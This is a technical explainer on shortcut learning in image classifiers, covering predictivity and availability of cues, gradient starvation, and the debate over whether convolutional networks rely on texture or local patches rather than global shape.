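# Shortcut learning in image classifiers, and bottlenecks that suppress local features in favour of global structure

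## What are shortcuts, local features and global structure?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "pneumonia". Most current classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until its answers match the labels on a large set of example pictures. Shortcut learning occurs when the network gets those answers right by using a cue that accompanies the label in the examples but not elsewhere, such as the grass under the cow or a marker that one hospital places on its scans. Many of these cues sit in small patches of the image, so researchers have built networks that limit what any single patch can contribute, which forces the network to use the way an object's parts fit together. Whether this helps depends on how much of the image a cue occupies and whether the cue reliably indicates the label, two properties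 that are easily confused.

### Training, testing and the cue that passes both

A developer usually starts with one pool of labelled images and splits it at random into a training set and a test set. During training, an algorithm feeds the network batches of training images, compares its outputs with the labels, and adjusts its weights (internal numbers) slightly to reduce the error. The developer then measures how many test images the network labels correctly. The network hasn't seen these images before, so it can't score highly just by memorising the training set.

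The random split also ensures that both sets come from the same cameras, places and habits of photography. The resulting score is the network's clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on new images from the same source as the training images. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on, and shifted accuracy is accuracy on images from the changed source. Shifts can be mundane, as in two examples Sara Beery gave in an MIT lecture in autumn 2024: a street-scene model starts to fail once there is snow on the ground, and a manufacturer updates the cameras on Google's Street View cars. Beery also warned that random splits often lead developers to expect far better performance than a model achieves in use.

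*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy dataset to show how a network can learn a shortcut. Every picture contained either a star or a moon. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The researchers trained a small network with three fully connected layers, meaning that each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. It did very well on new pictures that followed the same pattern. On pictures where position no longer predicted class, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had been sorting the pictures by position.

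At least three rules solve the training task: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. All three also solve a test on images from the same source, so a high score there doesn't show which rule the network has learned. Telling the rules apart requires images on which they give different answers. Moving the shapes exposes the position rule, and varying their size would expose the pixel count. A network that has learned a shortcut does well on the ordinary test set, unlike an overfitted network, which has fitted accidents of its particular training images and does badly there.

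The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a magazine essay on the same example, points out that position and shape are both valid solutions, and that nothing in the set-up gives a reason to expect the network to prefer shape. People who look at the pictures assume that shape is what matters, but the training data doesn't specify this. The rule the network learns depends on what training makes easy.

### Shortcuts and core features

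A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. A core feature is a cue that stays tied to the label when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which is about choosing algorithms and not about images, puts the contrast in terms of conditional independence. Write $y$ for the label, $c$ for the core feature and $s$ for the other cue. Then

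$$s \not\perp y \mid c \ \text{ in training}, \qquad s \perp y \mid c \ \text{ in deployment},$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of" and the bar means "once we know". During training, $s$ carries information about the label that $c$ lacks; in deployment it carries none. So a shortcut is not noise. On the training source it is real evidence, even for a model that already has the core feature, and a model that gives it up may lose some clean accuracy.

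*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three definitions of a shortcut from the literature: a feature that works on same-source data but fails under shift, a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes to the image can overturn. The first has the advantage that one can test for shortcuts by collecting changed images and measuring accuracy. It also means that whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on how the images change. Grass, for example, is a good cue for cows until the images include cows on beaches.

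Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the intended task. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses the example of sorting birds into landbirds and waterbirds. The water in the background is a spurious cue if the aim is to classify the bird, but it is the relevant feature if the aim is to classify by habitat, in which case the plumage is spurious. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection introduces. Waterbirds do spend more time near water, whereas a photographer's signature might appear only on the waterbird pictures because of how they were collected. Either kind of correlation can become a shortcut, and collecting more data in the same way does not necessarily remove it.

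### How much of the image a network combines

Two designs dominate image classification, and they bring distant parts of a picture together in different ways.

A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every location. *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a thought experiment in which the pixels of every image are scrambled in the same fixed way and the network is retrained. A fully connected network reaches the same accuracy as before, because its design doesn't take into account which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional network's design does, since each output depends only on nearby pixels, and moving an object moves the response to it. For this reason, Geirhos and colleagues say that a convolutional network's design would prevent it from using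 the star-and-moon shortcut, although elsewhere in the same paper they say only that convolutions make location harder to use.

The region of the input that can influence a given unit is its receptive field. One layer of 3-by-3 kernels gives each unit a field 3 pixels wide, a second layer widens it to 5 and a third to 7. Layers that skip positions, moving the kernel by more than one pixel at a time, speed up the growth. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the general formula for a network with $L$ layers, where layer $l$ has kernel width $k_l$ and step size $s_l$:

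$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i .$$

If the first of the three layers above moves two pixels at a time, the final receptive field is 11 pixels wide instead of 7. The formula gives 195 pixels for AlexNet, 212 for VGG-16 and 483 for ResNet-50. Input images are commonly 224 by 224 pixels, so the last layers of a ResNet-50 can in principle use the entire image.

In practice, a unit draws mostly on the middle of its receptive field, because central pixels reach it by many paths through the layers and pixels at the edge by very few. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved for simplified networks that influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve whose width grows only with the square root of the number of layers. A network four times as deep therefore has a nominal field about four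 times as wide, but its effective field, where most of the influence lies, is only twice as wide. Skipping positions and training both enlarge the effective field, so these proportions can change. A receptive field that covers the whole image lets the network combine distant parts, but the network may still reach its answer by adding up evidence from separate patches.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a vision transformer that cuts an image into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, so that a 224-by-224-pixel image yields 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a second learned list, the position embedding, which marks where the patch came from. In each of the self-attention layers that follow, every patch's representation takes in a weighted mixture of information from all the patches, near or far,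 and the network computes the weights from the patches' content. The network has to learn almost everything about how the patches relate in space from the training images.

Distant patches can therefore interact from the first layer. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured how far across the image the attention in each layer reached. The lowest layers mixed short-range and long-range attention, while the highest used almost only long-range attention. When they trained large transformers only on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, the lower layers did not learn short-range attention, and the models performed much worse. The comparison does not isolate the cause, but it suggests that a good classifier needs local detail early on. Early access to the whole image also does not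 protect a network from shortcuts. Tsoy (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, studied shortcuts in convolutional networks and a vision transformer, and found their effect spread through the layers in both.

### Local features, texture and global structure

A local feature is anything that can be identified from one small patch of an image. Texture, a fine pattern that repeats across a region, such as fur or grass, is one kind of local feature. Others include an eye, a wheel nut, a printed letter or a colour. Global structure is information that can be obtained only by combining distant parts of the image, such as the arrangement of an elephant's legs, trunk and head.

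Shape can be local or global. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) divides shape into the outline of the whole object and the shape of its parts. A small part, such as a curved beak, can fit inside a single patch, so its shape is a local feature. A network that uses shape therefore does not necessarily use global structure.

Whether a feature counts as local depends on the patch size chosen. Patch shuffling makes this choice explicit by cutting an image into a grid and rearranging the squares, which preserves whatever fits inside a square but destroys the overall arrangement. Burgert and colleagues used a 3-by-3 grid to disrupt global shape and a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. On a 224-pixel image, the squares are roughly 75 and 37 pixels wide, so a dog's face that stays intact in the coarse grid may be cut up in the fine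 one.

### Two distinctions, four combinations

Both local and global features can be shortcuts or core features. "Local" and "global" describe where in the image the information lies, whereas a feature is a shortcut or a core feature depending on whether its link with the label holds when conditions change. People discussing texture and shape often treat local features as unreliable and global ones as trustworthy.

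| | Shortcut | Core feature |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** | A hospital's metal token on a chest X-ray | The surface pattern of forest in a satellite image |
| **Global** | The position of the star or moon in the frame | The outline of the star or moon |

The metal token example comes from a pneumonia classifier that Geirhos and colleagues describe. The classifier worked well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital system, for instance from a token visible on the scan, and based much of its prediction on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

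Discussions of texture often leave out satellite images. Burgert and colleagues found that models for satellite and aerial images rely more on texture than models for ordinary photographs do. This reliance alone does not prove that texture is a sound cue, since networks also rely on shortcuts. But when the label is "forest", there is an obvious reason to expect texture to be reliable, because the pattern of the canopy is close to what the label means and no outline would identify a forest better.

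Position in the frame counts as global because a patch containing the tip of a star looks the same wherever the star is, so locating it requires relating the patch to the rest of the picture. A patient's sex may be a less artificial example. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) analysed a chest X-ray dataset and suggests that sex leaves a diffuse signal across the image instead of a mark in one place. A diffuse signal is not necessarily global, however, because it might still be readable from any one patch. The same analysis pointed to diffuse cues in one network and more localised cues in another that had the same data.

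A method that weakens local features acts on the rows of this table, but a user wants to move from the left column to the right.

### The tortoise and the sea turtle

Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier has to tell tortoises from sea turtles in photographs. Tortoises mostly appear on land and sea turtles mostly in water, and in the training data the background agrees with the label 95% of the time. Body shape, as the network reads it, agrees with the label 90% of the time. The animal's actual build may always distinguish the two, but the network misreads it in photographs where the animal is half hidden or seen from an awkward angle. The two cues err independently given the label, so among photographs of tortoises, a misleading background is equally common whether or not the network misreads the shape, and the same holds for sea turtles.

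In the new source, the photographs come from zoos, beaches and rescue centres, and the background agrees with the label only 50% of the time, which is chance level for two classes. Body shape still agrees 90% of the time. The errors are still independent, so multiplying the probabilities gives the mix of photographs in each source.

| Cues that agree with the label | Training source | After the shift |
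|---|---|---|
| Background and shape | 85.5% | 45% |
| Background only | 9.5% | 5% |
| Shape only | 4.5% | 45% |
| Neither | 0.5% | 5% |

A classifier that uses only the background has a clean accuracy of 95% and a shifted accuracy of 50%. One that uses only body shape scores 90% on both. A developer who compares the two on a same-source test set will therefore pick the background classifier, which is the wrong choice. This differs from the star-and-moon pictures, where the rules scored the same on the ordinary test.

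The background is a shortcut, and it is local because a small patch of sand or open water is enough to identify it. Body shape, meaning the proportions of shell, head and limbs, is a core feature, and it is global. A local shortcut paired with a global core feature is the most favourable case for any method that suppresses local features. If the shortcut were instead the animal's position in the frame, or if the core feature were the surface of a flipper, the same method could do nothing or do harm, even with the same percentages.

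## Why do networks learn the easy cue?

In the tortoise example, the background matched the label more often than body shape did, so a method that maximised accuracy on the training photographs would use it. But frequency alone doesn't explain every shortcut. In the star-and-moon pictures, shape predicted the label as well as position did, and the network still sorted by position. Networks sometimes even rely on a cue that is right less often than another cue in the same images.

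### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how often the cue indicates the right label in the training data. Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input. To vary one without the other, they generated artificial examples from two hidden numbers: $z_s$, an easy cue that stands in for a shortcut, and $z_c$, which stands in for the core feature. They drew each number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on $\mu_i$ for one class and on $-\mu_i$ for the other. The sign of the number serves as a guess at the label, and the guess is right more often when the two centres lie further apart. For a predictivity of $\rho_i$, the centre has to be at

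$$\mu_i = \sqrt{2}\,\operatorname{erf}^{-1}(2\rho_i - 1),$$

where $\operatorname{erf}^{-1}$ is the inverse of the error function, which relates distances along a bell curve to the area under it. A core feature that is right 90% of the time needs $\mu_c = \sqrt{2} \times 0.906 \approx 1.28$. An easy cue that is right 85% of the time needs $\mu_s = \sqrt{2} \times 0.733 \approx 1.04$.

The researchers then combined the two numbers into an input of 100 values, and this step sets the availability. Amplification multiplies a cue by a constant $\alpha_i$ before adding it to the input. This covers both strengthening a signal and repeating it, since copying a number into $k$ inputs multiplies the vector's length by $\sqrt{k}$. Nesting passes a cue through one or more random nonlinear layers, so a network has to undo more steps to recover it.

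Amplification adds no information, so it makes no difference to an ideal classifier. The core feature was 90% predictive and the easy cue 85%, and within each class the two had a correlation of 0.6. Given these values, the ideal classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the easy cue and is right 90.7% of the time, barely more often than with the core feature alone. A network that relies heavily on the easy cue therefore does not make the best use of its training data.

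To find out what a trained network had learned, Hermann and colleagues tested it on a grid of 900 combinations of the two cues, including some in which the cues disagreed. They scored its answers from −1 (follows only the core feature) to +1 (follows only the easy cue), then subtracted the ideal classifier's score to get what they call the shortcut bias. When both cues were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the easy cue even when it was less predictive than the core feature.

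The tests of depth used an easy cue set at 85% and amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. The bias grew with the number of layers. Networks that compute only weighted sums of their inputs showed almost none of it, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Nesting also biased the networks, which relied more on the cue beneath fewer layers when amplification was equal.

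In images, a factor much smaller than 64 was enough. The researchers drew a circle and a square at random positions in a 224-by-224-pixel picture and used the colour of each shape as a cue. They trained a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network with 18 layers, on these pictures. When the two colours were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's size. When the circle had four times the area of the square, the network was biased towards the circle's colour even when that colour was the less predictive cue. Both cues are local, because each shape fits inside a modest patch, so the bias came from how many pixels each cue covered rather than from a difference between local and global information.

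The same pattern appeared in Waterbirds, a benchmark of more natural images made by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of water or land. Hermann and colleagues fixed the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in the "wrong" habitat fell much further than it would have for an ideal classifier.

### What the kernel argument proves

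Hermann and colleagues also argue mathematically that the bias comes from nonlinearity. Their argument uses the neural tangent kernel, a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. As a network's layers become infinitely wide, training it becomes equivalent to using this similarity to predict new labels from the training labels. They calculated how sensitive the learned function was to a slight rescaling of each cue.

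For a linear network, the sensitivities to the two cues are equal whatever the amplification. For a network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, they are equal up to the eighth derivative and differ at the ninth. The sign of the difference is the sign of

$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2,$$

where $a_i$ is the amplification of cue $i$. The network is more sensitive to the cue for which amplification times $\mu$ is larger. By this formula, an easy cue at 85% overtakes a core feature at 90% once its amplification is $1.28/1.04 \approx 1.24$ times as large.

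The proof assumes a network with two fully connected layers, wide enough for the kernel to describe it, and data containing two cues with normal distributions and very little spread around each class's centre. It also replaces the true ReLU kernel with a quadratic formula. A cue with almost no spread is almost never wrong, so applying the result to cues that are 85% and 90% accurate is an extrapolation. The difference first appears in the ninth derivative, which gives the direction of the bias but doesn't show that it is large.

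Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, call the small-spread assumption risky and show that it hides an effect. They consider training data that fall into clusters, with most examples carrying the shortcut and a few contradicting it. Suppose cluster $k$ holds a share $\pi_k$ of the data, all clusters have the same spread $\sigma^2$, and their centres lie at distance 1 from the origin in perpendicular directions. A linear network trained on squared error then gives the direction of cluster $k$ a weight of size

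$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k}.$$

With no spread, every cluster has a weight of 1, however few examples it holds. With $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, a cluster with 45% of the data has a weight of 0.82 and one with 5% has a weight of 0.33, so a linear network can depend mainly on the shortcut.

This result conflicts less with the earlier one than it seems to. Hermann and colleagues measured how far a network departs from the ideal classifier for its training data, while the formula from Lim and colleagues describes the best linear fit to that data. In the linear fit, the shortcut dominates because it is common. A model with no bias towards available cues can therefore still learn a shortcut if it helps fit the training data.

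### How an early cue removes the training signal

Availability also affects the order in which a network learns cues, and that order can determine whether it learns some of them at all. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) gave the name "gradient starvation" to a process in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

The process follows from the usual training objective, the cross-entropy loss. For two classes, the loss on one example is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is positive when the network is right and grows with its confidence. The example's influence on the next update is proportional to

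$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}.$$

The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the margin has a magnitude of 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5, about 75 times smaller. Suppose grass alone brings most cow photographs to a margin of 5. Those photographs then contribute very little to later updates, so the network gets little training signal for the cow's shape, even though it is visible in all of them.

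Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned this into a formal definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data and $z_j^*$ the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

meaning that a stronger feature $i$ leaves the network with a weaker response to feature $j$. They proved that the stronger of two features starves the weaker when the two have unequal strengths and occur partly in the same examples. The proof covers two-class problems, two features and networks wide enough for the kernel approximation. As Hermann and colleagues point out, "strength" here mixes predictivity with availability.

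An experiment on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with artificial colours, supports the idea that the core feature goes unlearned. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so even a perfect reader of digits could score only 75%. Ordinary training gave a shifted accuracy of 23.7%, whereas a network trained on grey images reached 73%. When Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on large outputs, which prevents any one cue from driving the margin very high, shifted accuracy rose to 68.4%.

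The network still learned colour despite the penalty. On blank coloured images, the penalised and ordinary networks both scored 9.4%, because both still followed colour. But the penalised network was much less confident about these images and had also learned the digits, so the digits could outweigh the colour when both were present. The researchers tuned every method on the test images, so 68.4% is an optimistic figure for practical use. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the penalty raised accuracy on the group the network handled worst from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

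*Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features* reports a related effect in convolutional networks trained on small photographs with an added patch. Much of their loss in accuracy came from forgetting features that did not involve the patch.

Starvation under cross-entropy can't be the whole explanation, because Hermann and colleagues trained their networks on squared error and still found the bias. Lim and colleagues proved that as the penalty on a linear network's outputs becomes very strong, its decision boundary approaches the one it would learn from squared error, and that boundary can also depend on the shortcut. When the dominant cue stays reliable, starvation is harmless and may even prevent overfitting.

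### Cues that need few parameters

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) made colour, shape, scale and orientation equally predictive. Their training sets showed simple shapes on a black background, and each of the four cues gave the label perfectly. They trained a fully connected network, a 20-layer convolutional ResNet and a vision transformer, each from ten random starts. They then tested the networks on new combinations of the cues, such as a small blue triangle, to see which cue each had used.

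The fully connected network, the transformer and the ResNet all relied on colour. The first two followed it so completely that their answers matched the other cues only at chance level. The ResNet also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed colour from the set of valid cues, scale took its place.

To explain the ranking, they looked for the smallest ResNet that could learn each cue on its own. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even the largest network they tried, with 273,000 parameters, could not learn orientation. Earlier theoretical work suggests that randomly chosen weights produce functions with short descriptions far more often than complicated ones. Weight settings that implement a colour rule should therefore be more common than those that implement an orientation rule, and training should be more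 likely to arrive at a colour rule.

Two further tests are consistent with this. In the first, the training loss rose more gently around colour solutions than around orientation solutions. In the second, the researchers took a network that used one cue, disturbed its weights and retrained it on data where all the cues worked. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large disturbances, while those that had used shape, scale or orientation drifted towards colour. The match with parameter counts is imperfect, because shape solutions withstood larger disturbances than scale solutions despite needing more parameters. The counts also come from one family of convolutional networks, and the cues that need the fewest parameters might differ in another design.

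### Shortcuts as a comparison between two features

Li and colleagues propose a definition that compares two features within a particular classifier. Take all pairs of images that differ in feature $\alpha$ but agree in feature $\beta$. Let $S_\alpha$ be the rate at which the classifier gives both images the same label, minus the rate at which they really have the same label. Define $S_\beta$ in the same way from pairs that differ in $\beta$ but agree in $\alpha$. Then $\alpha$ is a shortcut relative to $\beta$ if $S_\alpha < S_\beta$, and the shortcut bias is

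$$\frac{S_\beta - S_\alpha}{2}.$$

A classifier that sorts tortoises from sea turtles by background alone gives different labels to two tortoises if one is on land and the other is in water. They have the same build and should get the same label, so $S_{\text{background}} = -1$. It gives the same label to a tortoise and a sea turtle that are both on land, when they should get different ones, so $S_{\text{build}} = +1$. Its bias is 1, the maximum. A classifier that always sorted them correctly by build would have a bias of 0.

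The definition applies to any two features. Li and colleagues prove that if a task has a core feature that matches the label perfectly, every classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut relative to that feature. They construct this shortcut from the classifier's own outputs, so the theorem doesn't show that the mistakes come from a cue a person would recognise.

Their main result comes from modelling training as a game. Each training image can push the weights towards the core feature or the shortcut, and whichever choice reduces the loss more spreads through the population of images. The images end up pushing towards the shortcut if every update averages over the whole training set, but towards the core feature if each update uses a small random batch. The model assumes that the network already contains separate subnetworks for the two features and that only these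 two choices exist.

In a test on Colored MNIST, the gradients grouped the images by colour after full-batch training and by digit after training with batches of 128. The reported accuracies, 97.1% and 98.1%, are clean accuracies, so they don't measure how accurate either network would be if the colours changed. Nearly all image classifiers already train on small batches, and many still learn shortcuts. This is consistent with the paper's account, in which a network that learns a lot about the shortcut early on may not recover.

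### Which architectures are most susceptible?

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, tested how much three kinds of network rely on the same shortcut. They added a white square of 4 by 4 pixels to every training image, in a different place for each class, and then compared accuracy on test images with and without the square. Vision transformers lost the most accuracy without the square, followed by fully connected networks and then convolutional networks. Higher learning rates increased reliance on the square.

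The four datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Each has ten classes and between 50,000 and about 73,000 standard training images, which are only 28 or 32 pixels wide. Transformers usually need far more data than this.

The kind of shortcut matters too. The white square looked the same in every class and only its position indicated the label, so it was a global cue despite its small size. As with the star and the moon, position is harder to use for a convolutional network than for a transformer, which receives it along with each patch. The ranking may therefore reflect how well each design uses position. In the experiment by Scimeca and colleagues, where colour was the easiest cue, the convolutional network relied on it as well.

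Pre-training can reverse the order. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) trained networks on a large general collection of photographs, then on Waterbirds, and recorded worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

| Photographs used for pre-training | Vision transformers | Convolutional networks |
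|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million | 71.7–89.3% | 75.1–80.5% |
| 1.3 million | 41.8–46.7% | 60.3–64.9% |

After pre-training on the larger dataset, the two bigger transformers beat every convolutional network, including one with more than twice as many parameters as either. After pre-training on the smaller dataset, every transformer did worse than every convolutional network. The developers also altered the pre-training images differently for the two groups of transformers, so the amount of data may not explain the whole gap. Ghosal and colleagues also found that restricting a transformer's attention to nearby patches made it much less robust to the misleading backgrounds. Access to the whole image seems to have helped here, but it may have made the shortcut easier to use in the white-square experiment.

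### Why fine patterns are easy to extract

A fine pattern such as grass or fur scores highly on each component of availability. It repeats, so many parts of the image carry the same evidence. A 224 by 224 pixel image contains 1,024 non-overlapping windows of 7 by 7 pixels, so a meadow that fills half of it supplies about 500 views of grass, while the arrangement of the cow's head, body and legs appears once.

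Fine patterns also tend to cover many pixels. Lim and colleagues calculated availability from the kernel of a small network and found that availability rose as they enlarged a planted patch from 1 to 7 pixels across. In Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues made networks rely more on the bird by enlarging it or by deleting parts of the background. A cue doesn't have to be large, though. The white square in the planted-shortcut experiment covered only about 2% of each image, but it was bright and always present, and its position always matched the class.

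Finally, a network can detect a fine pattern within a few layers. Three layers of 3-by-3 kernels cover a window 7 pixels wide, which may be enough to recognise grass. Relating a head to a distant leg takes a much wider window and more steps of computation. When Hermann and colleagues blurred the fine detail out of the Waterbirds backgrounds, the networks relied more on the birds. The background was the shortcut in those images, but in satellite photographs of forest the easy cue may also be the core feature.

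## Do image classifiers rely on local detail?

Fine patterns are easy to extract, but networks trained on ordinary photographs don't necessarily depend on them. Networks could still label pictures after researchers had scrambled the objects' overall shape, but they did badly on sketches, which keep the shape and lose the texture. These results didn't fit what many researchers assumed until about 2018, that a convolutional network assembles edges into parts and parts into whole objects, and so recognises things by shape.

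### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first compared how well people and networks recognised pictures without texture. They turned 160 photographs of objects into black silhouettes and line drawings, and four networks trained on ImageNet recognised far fewer of these than people did. But the networks had not been trained on silhouettes or line drawings, so they may have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar, regardless of which cue they normally used.

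The researchers therefore made pictures that looked more natural but combined the shape of one class with the texture of another. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of a second. The shapes came from the 160 photographs, which showed single objects on white backgrounds, and the textures came from 48 other pictures, such as a close-up of elephant skin. For objects without a typical surface, such as bottles, the texture picture showed many of them side by side. All the source pictures came from 16 everyday classes, and all four networks had labelled every one correctly. The researchers made five pictures for each pairing of a shape class with a texture class, or 1,280 in total. In 80 of them the two classes were the same, which left 1,200 in which shape and texture conflicted.

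Ten people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture. For people and networks alike, the shape bias is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t},$$

where $n_s$ is the number of answers that name the class of the shape and $n_t$ the number that name the class of the texture. Answers that name neither class drop out.

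People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64% when shown a cat with elephant skin.

Several controls supported the contrast between people and networks. A second group of people, told to ignore the shape and name the texture, still had a substantial shape bias. Much deeper and wider networks also favoured texture, as did a network trained on a different photograph collection. The architecture alone doesn't determine the bias, though, because ResNet-50 reached a shape bias of 81% after training on photographs repainted in the style of random paintings. The networks' preference for texture was weaker in one control, where the researchers filled a silhouette of one class with the texture of another and left the background white.

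### Classifying from patches in any order

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) measured how well a network can classify images using only local detail. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of the 3-by-3 kernels in a ResNet-50 with 1-by-1 kernels, which cover a single position and so don't widen the receptive field. Units in the resulting BagNets have receptive fields of at most 9-by-9, 17-by-17 or 33-by-33 pixels, depending on the version.

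A BagNet turns each patch $x_p$ into a list of 2,048 features, $f(x_p)$. A linear classifier with weights $w_c$ converts the list into evidence for class $c$, and the network averages the evidence over all $P$ patches:

$$e_c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} w_c^{\top} f(x_p).$$

An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the network has no information about where the patches were. Brendel and Bethge point out that for such a model, a picture of five detached wheels would contain more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle.

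With 33-pixel patches, each covering about 2% of a standard ImageNet picture, the network's five best guesses out of 1,000 possible labels included the right one for 87.6% of images. With 17-pixel patches the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 92.9%.

BagNets add up evidence patch by patch, so one can look up which patches contributed most. They recognised flamingos by their beaks and book jackets by their lettering. They often recognised the tench, a large freshwater fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers tend to hold the fish up for the camera. The beak and the fingers are both local cues, and neither is a texture, but only the beak is a core feature. The fingers are a shortcut, since a tench photographed under water has no fingers around it.

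The BagNets' accuracy shows that local evidence is enough for most of ImageNet. It doesn't show that ordinary networks use the evidence in the same way, so Brendel and Bethge looked for signs that they do. In a BagNet, hiding several well-separated patches at once lowers the evidence for a class by the sum of what hiding each one alone would take away. If $\ell(x)$ is the evidence for the class in image $x$ and $\delta_i$ is the change that hides patch $i$, then

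$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big[\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\big].$$

Brendel and Bethge tested whether ordinary networks relate distant parts of an image to each other. They compared the effect of masking several parts together with the sum of the effects of masking each part alone. The two can differ when a network relates those parts to each other. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than about 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more.

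They also tested VGG-16 on pictures rebuilt to keep the local patterns but scramble the layout. Its top-five accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of these pictures very hard to recognize. However, the rebuilding algorithm matches statistics of a network's internal features, which makes VGG-16's success less surprising, and it doesn't work for ResNets. In these tests, VGG-16 came close to a bag of local features, while ResNet-50 and its deeper relatives resembled one only in part.

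### Objections to the cue-conflict pictures

Burgert and colleagues dispute that the networks' answers on the cue-conflict pictures show a reliance on texture. They object that style transfer copies colours and pieces of outline along with texture, so a network that answers "chair" for a boat repainted with chairs may be responding to part of a chair's shape. They add that the borrowed texture also fills the background, so it covers far more of the picture than the shape does. Their last methodological objection is that the human participants' icons were silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

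They also argue that testing a network on images with two conflicting cues is a poor way to find out which cue it depends on. A network may classify these artificial images by the more conspicuous cue and still depend mainly on the other one in ordinary photographs.

Good evidence supports the objection about backgrounds. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) compared the original pictures with versions that had no texture outside the object. Across 86 networks, shape bias rose substantially when the background texture was removed. For an ordinary network, the increase was about as large as the one from training on repainted photographs. This fits the weaker result that Geirhos and colleagues obtained with filled silhouettes, and the tendency of networks to favour cues that cover more pixels.

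The objection about icons is harder to assess. People who were told to name the texture still leaned towards shape, but they were clicking on the same icons. The pictures themselves may have affected people's measured shape bias more than the icons did. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures. Their agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If people often can't tell what a texture is supposed to be, they will rarely name its class, and their shape bias will be high for that reason alone.

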